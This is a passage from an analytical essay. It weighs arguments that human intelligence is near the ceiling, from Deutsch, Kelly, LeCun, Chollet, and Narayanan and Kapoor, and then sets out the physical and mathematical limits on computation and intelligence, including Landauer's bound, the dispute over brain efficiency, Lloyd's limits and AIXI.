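Most people who hold this position accept that machines can work faster than brains and run in many copies, but doubt that this would produce a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. Some think human understanding has no limit, and some deny that minds can be ranked on any scale of intelligence. Others think human ability comes mostly from culture and tools, so a better brain would add little.

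### Universal explainers

David Deutsch made the most ambitious argument of this kind in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which concludes that people can understand anything that can be understood. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains only lack speed or memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that no amount of such help would be enough, he is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Readers of the forum LessWrong debated this argument in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*.

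In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applied this to the worry that people might be to AI as insects are to people. He argued that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other, so human brains can think anything that an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can equalise both.

If brains are universal, it is odd that they achieved so little for so long. Deutsch argues that early societies depended on copying traditions faithfully, so for hundreds of thousands of years they trained children out of trying anything new. This would explain the long wait before farming and weaken Bostrom's claim that humans are barely intelligent enough for civilisation, since their brains would have been good enough all along. But there is little direct evidence of how prehistoric adults treated children's ideas.

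A more serious problem is that universality leaves out time. Suppose a machine carries out a million simple steps per second, about as many as a personal computer of the mid-1980s. In an hour it carries out 3.6 billion. Someone working with pencil and paper at one step per second, without sleep or mistakes, would need 114 years to do the same. At a billion steps per second, a modest rate today, an hour of the machine's work would take the person 114,000 years, so they would die long before finishing even though they can perform every step.

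Deutsch would tell this person to use a computer, which would provide the answer but perhaps not an understanding of it. He quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. One LessWrong reader replied that the pencil helped because the important results ended up back in Einstein's head, where he could reason with them. The reader also imagined teaching a kindergarten child to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic. The child could then carry out any operation a computer can, without knowing what it was for.

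Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing, so he cannot infer universal understanding from universal computation alone. He needs the further claim that an explanation only superhuman minds could understand would be supernatural. But an explanation could be too big for people to understand. A theory might have a thousand parts that make sense only when considered together. People could only check it piece by piece, but a mind with a large enough working memory could grasp it without breaking any law of nature.

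Deutsch's own field, quantum computing, shows how much speed can matter even when two machines can compute the same functions. For some problems, such as factoring a very large number, the best known methods for conventional computers would take too long to be practical, even though those computers could solve the problems in theory.

So even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, people may still fall far short of the best possible mind. Many goals have deadlines, and a cure that took 114,000 years to find would come too late for the patient who needed it. His claim that technology will equalise speed and memory is a prediction about engineering. The slow rate at which people take in and give out information counts against that prediction, at least if the neuroscientist Anthony Zador is right that neural engineering may never overcome this limit.

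### Many abilities and no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so calling a machine smarter than humans is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but nobody would call squirrels more intelligent overall. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly calls the phrase "smarter than humans in every way" circular, because it leaves "smarter" undefined.

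Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that human intelligence only seems general to us. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his explanation that people are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems we cannot imagine. As an example of a human weakness, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore many sequences of moves.

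Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so in theory its architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

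Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that it would not matter if brains were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On their account, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot see what they are missing. This is much the same as the objection to Deutsch.

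The fraction would be tiny for a machine too, since Tegmark's arithmetic about cat pictures showed that any network that fits inside the universe must fail at almost every possible function. The comparison that matters is between people and machines on tasks that somebody has a reason to care about, and LeCun's view implies that machines could do much better than us on those. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is "actually any good at chess", and answer that he is good only by human standards.

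They propose replacing artificial general intelligence as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. LeCun had already accepted that machines will one day outdo people in every field where people show intelligence, in a remark that a reader quotes in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of one of his talks. So LeCun agrees with Kelly that intelligence has no single scale, but doesn't share the belief that little lies above us.

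The need to specialise could still limit what any one machine can do. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at each than a specialist with the same resources, because different tasks compete for space in the network. They allow an exception for systems that send each task to a specialised part. This exception is large because a collection of excellent specialists working together would be a superintelligence by the usual definition.

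#### Does mathematics rule out general intelligence?

Critics of the idea of general intelligence often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is roughly that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads three times and has to predict the next toss. If every sequence of four tosses is equally likely, three heads followed by a tail is as likely as four heads, so no way of predicting the toss is better than a guess. The same is true however many tosses the person has seen.

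Eliezer Yudkowsky answers in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, that sequences in the real world are not all equally likely. They tend to have patterns, and some methods can learn many more kinds of pattern than others.

Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting a coin. The narrowest always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others. A more general method is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the probability of heads at

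(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Before any tosses, this rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, about two thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, and after a few hundred tosses it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start.

But Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, so it cannot learn their order. If the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated, the rule settles on a probability of one third for heads. Someone using it would always bet on tails and be right two thirds of the time. A person would soon notice the pattern and then be right every time. People are therefore more general predictors than Laplace's rule, and a learner that could find subtler patterns would be more general than people. The theorem is true, but one mind can still be better than another across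 the problems that actually come up.

#### Comparing minds without a scale

One system can also be better than another on every dimension even if the dimensions do not form a single scale. If one runner is faster than another at every distance from 100 metres to the marathon, we can call her the better runner without deciding how much each distance counts. Tegmark compares systems goal by goal in the same way. His ordering also avoids Pinker's charge of circularity, because he defines "more intelligent" by success at particular goals.

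A single exception, such as remembering where acorns are buried, would break a strict ordering of minds by intelligence, but it would not prevent a machine from being a superintelligence. The objection does count against the claim that machines could be a thousand times more intelligent than people, because intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement.

### Brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that a better brain would achieve little by itself. He was disputing the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine slightly more intelligent than people designs a better one, which designs a better one still.

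Chollet held that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He argued that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is wired for hands that grab and eyes that move with a head. Children who grow up in the wild without human company never fully acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language and never seen writing. Chollet compared improving only the brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't raise output if everything else stays the same.

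He also argued that if brains were the main limit, people with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and gain great power, but that mostly they don't. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body today "would likely not develop greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human".

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why these arguments would not also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, and the most intelligent of them do not build rockets. People differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzees, because all human brains have roughly the same design. The careers of people with high IQs are therefore weak evidence of what a differently designed mind could do.

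Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind had announced that October. People had built up knowledge of the board game Go over many centuries and passed it on through teachers and recorded games. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without using any of this knowledge, and after three days it was far better than any human player.

The program also supports part of Chollet's view, because it needed an environment and a great deal of experience, which it got by playing almost five million games. But the environment was a simulation, so the experience took days rather than lifetimes. A machine studying how a drug affects people over ten years could not gain experience this quickly unless someone could simulate the human body accurately. Yudkowsky allows for some delay of this kind, guessing that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but could not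 do new experiments in physics or biology, might make progress only 50 times faster.

Culture is less of an obstacle for machines than Chollet suggested. Unlike a child raised in the wild, an AI can start with much of what people have written. It may also be able to use their software and search their databases. If culture accounts for most of human ability, a machine gains an advantage by absorbing more of it than any person can.

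Chollet has since shifted his focus from the setting of intelligence to the efficiency of the learner. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. This lets researchers compare a person with a machine in the same setting. He published a set of visual puzzles to test the idea, and in 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build artificial general intelligence.

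Chollet still thinks intelligence has a ceiling. In a later post, he called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" (Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*). In his view, improving intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. For example, if a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, anyone who has watched it for long enough will always bet on heads and win 73 percent of the time. More intelligence cannot raise that figure.

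There must be a limit to how much a learner can get from a given amount of experience. The post does not establish how close people are to it, although they learn from far fewer examples than language models have needed. Even if people were at the limit, a machine with the same efficiency and a thousand times as much experience would become much more skilled. If intelligence is defined as the ability to reach goals, that machine would be more intelligent.

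Chollet also has a low opinion of present AI systems, which he says "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot perform any job from 2022 from start to finish (quoted in Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). Even if he is right, the limits of today's products are weak evidence about the best possible mind.

### People with tools

Another way to argue that machines will not leave people behind is to count the machines as part of what people can do. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using technology. Human techne has grown enormously while brains have barely changed.

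Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They think AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades while people stayed in control. Much of the essay is about how quickly businesses adopt new technology, but one part is about the limits of human ability.

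Narayanan and Kapoor replace intelligence with power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people can alter the planet's climate and their prehistoric ancestors could not, although the two are biologically almost the same. The difference lies in knowledge and tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that biology does not set the limit on human ability. They count AI as one more tool, and see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

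They think chess is a misleading counterexample, because people lose at it through lack of speed, and few real tasks depend on very fast calculation or reactions. They admit that a player with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program recommends. But where speed matters outside chess, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

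They also argue that in many tasks people are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error even the best possible predictor would make. For the coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, it is 27 percent. If elections are partly random in a similar way, a perfect forecaster would still get some wrong, and good human forecasters may already do almost as well.

#### The two predictions

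To make this testable, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions. The first is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly teams of people, and especially if they have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

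The self-interest condition excludes many existing experiments. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to report whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so persuading them to donate is weak evidence that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

They acknowledge that the predictions are not fully precise. People tend to be poorly calibrated, meaning events they call 80 percent likely happen more often or less often than that. They also run out of patience in long arguments. It is unclear whether an AI that won only because it lacked these minor weaknesses would count as meaningfully better.

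#### Replies

Critics object that, by definition, AI can never outperform people with AI, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team that includes it. The team can keep up even if the person contributes nothing, as happened in chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people and programs played as teams, and for some years good teams could beat programs playing alone. As the programs improved, the human partners stopped adding anything, and the teams matched the programs only because the people followed the programs' recommendations.

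People have also been limited by more than speed. Scientists had computers and plenty of time, but for about a decade their best methods for predicting the shapes of proteins scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest cases in a regular competition. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Irreducible error cannot explain that failure, because a proof does not depend on chance.

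Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that scientists use AlphaFold as a tool, so it has increased human power. That is correct, and it matters for their main concern, who will be in control. But the answer doesn't support the claim that little lies above human intelligence, because they would still be conceding that the tool found something people could not find without it.

The comparison with prehistoric people also leaves out that humans needed intelligence to make and use tools. A chimpanzee in a well-equipped laboratory would not discover a vaccine. Tools multiply the abilities of minds that can use them, and a mind that used them better than people do would gain more. AI systems can already write and run programs and give work to other AI systems.

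In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and say they do not know what will follow the world they describe. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong general AI exists, and that strong general AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagree about how likely that is.

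Thompson, a journalist, called the essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI and pointed out in May 2026 that US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. These figures support the essay's claim that the economic effects will be gradual, but they are weak evidence about the limits of intelligence, because even a very capable system can take years to spread through an economy.

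### What would count against each claim

Some of these claims are partly matters of definition, and others make predictions that could fail.

| Claim | How far it can be tested | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand anything that can be understood (Deutsch) | Hardly at all, since any failure could be due to too little time or help | Machines keep succeeding with theories that experts cannot learn to explain or use, even after years of study with every available aid |
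| Technology can equalise speed and memory (Deutsch) | Yes, though it may take decades | Brain implants and other aids improve, but people remain far slower than machines at the same thinking |
| "Smarter than humans" is meaningless (Kelly) | Only in part, because it is mostly about the meaning of a word | One system beats the best people at almost every cognitive task |
| Specialists beat generalists that have the same resources (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Yes | A general system without specialised parts matches the best specialists in many fields, using no more computing power |
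| A better brain alone gains little (Chollet in 2017) | Yes | An AI with the same tools, data and time as a good research team discovers far more |
| Learning efficiency has a ceiling, beyond which little improvement is possible (Chollet's later view) | Only for particular tasks, where researchers can calculate the best possible result | On tasks where people seemed close to the ceiling, a machine learns much more from the same experience |
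| AI is not more intelligent than people using AI (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Only if the person's contribution is measured separately | In most skilled work, experts who can overrule an AI get worse results than the AI alone |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes | An AI clearly beats teams of trained forecasters with simple tools on a large set of new questions |
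| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes, but ethics limits the experiments | An AI persuades clearly more people than trained persuaders do to accept a real loss |

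## What physics and mathematics allow, and where the brain stands

Step 3 is that no physical law makes the brain the best arrangement of matter for processing information. We can test this by comparing the brain with the limits physicists have derived for the energy efficiency and speed of computers. A limit on intelligence is harder to derive because it requires a definition of intelligence precise enough to calculate with.

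### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit always releases some heat. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. Before someone resets a bit to 0, it could be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the lost information must go somewhere. If it isn't in another part of the computer, it is in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The least heat per erased bit, the Landauer limit, is

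*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

To compare the brain with this limit, we need to know how much computing it does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. A computer might need only one operation to model the effect of a signal, or up to a hundred if details of chemistry and learning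 matter. The plausible range is therefore 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

If a 20-watt brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, each operation uses 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, nearly seven million times the Landauer limit. The ratio is about 670 million at the low end of Carlsmith's range and about 67,000 at the high end.

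These ratios are rough for two reasons. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and a single arithmetic operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits. Carlsmith also estimated how much computing a machine would need to match the brain's performance, which may differ from how much the brain does. If the chemistry inside neurons does far more computing than most neuroscientists think, the brain is closer to the limit than it appears. However, the brain's 20 watts is only enough to erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second, and the physicist David Wolpert expects that it actually erases far fewer. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to send one bit along its fibre.

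The limit also applies only to operations that lose information. NOT loses none, since you can work out the input from the output. AND loses some, because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps alone, for example by keeping a copy of the inputs. In principle, then, computation has no minimum energy requirement, apart from the energy needed to remove errors. Neither brains nor today's computers work this way.

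### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If so, computer hardware could keep improving long after it matched the brain. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argued that the brain is close to the practical limit, so hardware will have made most of its possible improvement by the time it matches the brain.

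Cannell's argument starts from the reliability of switches. At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell calculates that a switch using that little energy would be wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it would still be wrong about 1 percent of the time, and a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, fifty times the limit.

A synapse also does more than flip a bit. Cannell compares a signal crossing a synapse to a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. The synapse represents the result by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. Because that number varies randomly, 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. He calculates that all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending reliable signals along the brain's enormous length of wiring takes about another watt. Since he puts the brain's power at 10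 watts, he concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a device of its size.

This would also explain why brains are slow. If the same circuits ran a thousand times faster, they would use a thousand times the power, and a head-sized object would have to get rid of about 10 kilowatts of heat.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes each part of the argument. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy than the Landauer limit, but a computer could in principle recover the extra energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require a machine to multiply by letting particles through a membrane. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital multiplier could in principle use less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's calculation. Moving information has no minimum energy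 requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. This restriction makes the claim much weaker, because it now depends on which machines engineers can build.

Cannell's case is weakest on wires. Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Since the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, they lose roughly a million times more than they have to. Chip makers could avoid this by putting a tiny voltage converter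 at every switch, or by inventing a switch that works at low voltage. Byrnes thinks no physical law rules this out, but it would be extremely hard to manufacture.

Another critic tested Cannell's limit on a cable that anyone can buy. When 1 watt is fed into 100 metres of it, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the 10 that Cannell regarded as the minimum. The cable is much too thick to fit on a chip, but a real law of thermodynamics would apply to thick cables too. The example appears in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announced the results of a contest, partly funded by Cannell, for the best technical comments on his claims. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

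So physics leaves a lot of room above the brain, as step 3 requires. Cannell may still be right that engineers will find it hard to beat the brain's energy efficiency with familiar methods, but a machine does not have to be efficient to be intelligent. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a computer with human-level abilities would still be cheap to run if it used a thousand times the brain's power. That is about 20 kilowatts, which costs about $3.40 an hour at the price American households pay. A large data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

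### How AI chips compare

Today's AI chips may use more energy per operation than the brain. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision and draws up to 700 watts. At that power, each operation uses 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, which is 35 times as much as the brain uses if it does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the brain does only 10<sup>13</sup>, the chip uses about a third as much energy per operation as the brain, and if the brain does 10<sup>17</sup>, the chip uses 3,500 times as much. Newer chips use less energy per operation, especially for less precise arithmetic.

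Counting operations can also mislead. A comment on the award announcement objected that the number of signals crossing synapses does not measure performance, even if each signal is as efficient as possible. If a person takes two minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers, their brain uses 2,400 joules in that time, while a chip needs far less than a millionth of a joule. The brain's hardware is much better suited to recognising a friend in a crowd.

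Ganguli (2026), a neuroscientist and physicist at Stanford, gives a larger gap in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*. Training a language model can take tens of megawatts, about a million times the power of a brain. Ganguli attributes the gap to digital computing itself, which uses a lot of energy to make every tiny step fast and reliable. In a brain, molecules drift and synapses often fail to pass on a signal, but the final result is good enough for the animal to survive. Neurons can also add with almost no extra energy, because voltages that arrive at the same place sum by the laws of electricity, whereas a chip needs many transistors to add two numbers.

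However, the factor of a million compares power, and a brain takes far longer to train. Training a model for three months at 20 megawatts takes about 43,000 megawatt-hours, while a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. The energy ratio is about 12,000, and a company can copy the trained model as often as it likes. Brains are still far more energy-efficient, but this gap mainly makes machine intelligence more expensive.

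### The most a kilogram of matter could compute

Lloyd asked how fast a computer could be if nothing but the laws of physics held it back. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

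2*E* / π*ħ*

operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't help, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. The limit for a one-kilogram computer is therefore about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

Nobody expects to build such a computer. It would have to turn all its matter into energy and use all that energy for computing, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off, would have to flow through a machine the size of a laptop. Gravity may lower the limit further. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, the limit is a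 thousand times lower for a machine that performs many operations at once, and a billion times lower for one that works step by step.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is a better guide to what might be possible. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the computer would perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>25</sup> times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, since reading a memory of even 10<sup>23</sup> bits at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years. But even a machine 10<sup>18</sup> times slower than this would perform about 10 million times as many operations a second as Carlsmith estimates for the brain.

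### A score for intelligence

More computing is not the same as more intelligence. To put a ceiling on intelligence itself, we need a way to measure it, and Tegmark's goal-by-goal ordering has no units. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists, proposed a formula that gives every possible agent a number:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

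- *π* is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and Υ(*π*) is its intelligence.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. The rewards define the task.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. (It has nothing to do with energy here.)
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
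- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments.

The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 1 and 3 bits and so weights of 1/2 and 1/8. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other would score 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475. An agent that earned 0.8 and 1 would score 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525. The formula ranks the second agent higher, whereas Tegmark's ordering could not rank them, because each does better in one environment. The "no free lunch" theorem does not apply with these weights, because it holds only if simple and patternless worlds count equally.

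The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. AIXI treats every environment in the set as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. It then chooses the action that leads to the most reward over the period it plans for, on average across the hypotheses. It explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward later, without needing a separate instruction to do so.

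No computer can run AIXI. To weigh its hypotheses exactly, it would have to know what every possible program eventually does, and no general method can identify which programs run forever without producing anything. Computable agents can get closer and closer to AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues point out that for the brute-force versions, steady gains in intelligence take very rapidly growing amounts of computing. AIXI is also the best only on average, so an agent built for a particular environment can do better there.

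The most serious criticism is that *K*, the length of a program, depends on the programming language, or more exactly on which universal computer serves as the reference machine. One machine can imitate another using an interpreter of fixed length, so the choice changes *K* by at most a constant. But if the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, an environment's weight could still change by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself described reference machines on which the simplest worlds punish the agent forever if it departs from a fixed routine, such as sitting still. AIXI would then sit still for as long as this earned it a little reward, and would never discover that the punishment wasn't real. They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective.

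Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, do not use the score literally. They suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of current or future human interest, though this would weaken the proofs about AIXI. Someone would then have to decide which tasks those are. Nobody can calculate a person's score, so we cannot use the formula to work out how far people are below the maximum.

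AIXI does make one ceiling precise, because its prediction method makes the fewest errors possible from a given amount of data, averaged over all environments with the weights AIXI uses. People seem closer to this ceiling on data efficiency than present machines. Ganguli estimates that language models train on about ten trillion words and that a person encounters about a hundred million. The comparison is not quite fair, since people also learn from their senses and inherit a brain shaped by evolution, but the gap is a factor of 100,000, so people could still be ahead after a large correction.

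### Limits that bind any mind

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on even the most intelligent machine: the laws of physics, the pace of real time, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, the amount of work some problems take, and logic.

The best-known limit from logic is the halting problem. No program, however intelligent its maker, can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. People face the same limit unless Penrose is right that they can do what no computer can.

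That leaves many cases a better mind could still settle. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which five-state Turing machines stop when they start on a blank tape. Mathematicians have also designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but mathematicians can't prove this from those axioms alone. Greater mathematical ability could make a lot of difference for machines between these two sizes.

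Other problems are solvable but take too long. If a task takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, adding 1 to *n* doubles the work. According to *Computational capacity of the universe*, the whole universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations since it began. The table shows the largest *n* that various computers could handle if a task took *n*<sup>3</sup> steps and if it took 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

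| Computing available | Largest *n* for *n*<sup>3</sup> steps | Largest *n* for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a year (about one brain) | 30 million | 74 |
| 10<sup>40</sup> a second for a year (a kilogram of ordinary matter) | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 157 |
| 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> a second for a year (Lloyd's limit) | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 193 |
| 10<sup>120</sup> in total (the universe so far) | 10<sup>40</sup> | 398 |

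Mathematicians have proved that some problems need exponential time, such as working out who wins from any given position in chess extended to boards of any size. They believe the same of many other problems but haven't proved it, and a better mathematician might find a shortcut. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this conjecture, the work of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together must grow exponentially. A refutation would mean that the work grows more slowly, though it could still grow very fast.

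These limits apply to the hardest cases and to exact answers. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a set of points, but in 2006 researchers proved that they had found the shortest one through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Chess programs cannot work out every line of play, yet they beat every human. Exponential problems therefore leave a lot of room, though not unlimited room, for intelligence to exceed ours.

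In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the starting conditions are measured 1,000 times more precisely, the error takes about ten more doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast stays useful for 20 more days. Measuring them a million times more precisely would add only 40 days. Even this is too optimistic for weather, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster. The usual estimate is that day-by-day weather forecasts cannot reach much beyond two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster could get closer to that limit and prepare better for several possible outcomes.

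Experiments take time too. If half of a ten-year project is spent waiting for patients to respond to a drug, a machine that thinks infinitely fast would still need five years. Yudkowsky guesses that thinking 1,000 times faster might speed up research 50 times, which implies that unavoidable waiting takes up only about 2 percent of researchers' time. The share is surely much higher in drug trials. A machine could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments.

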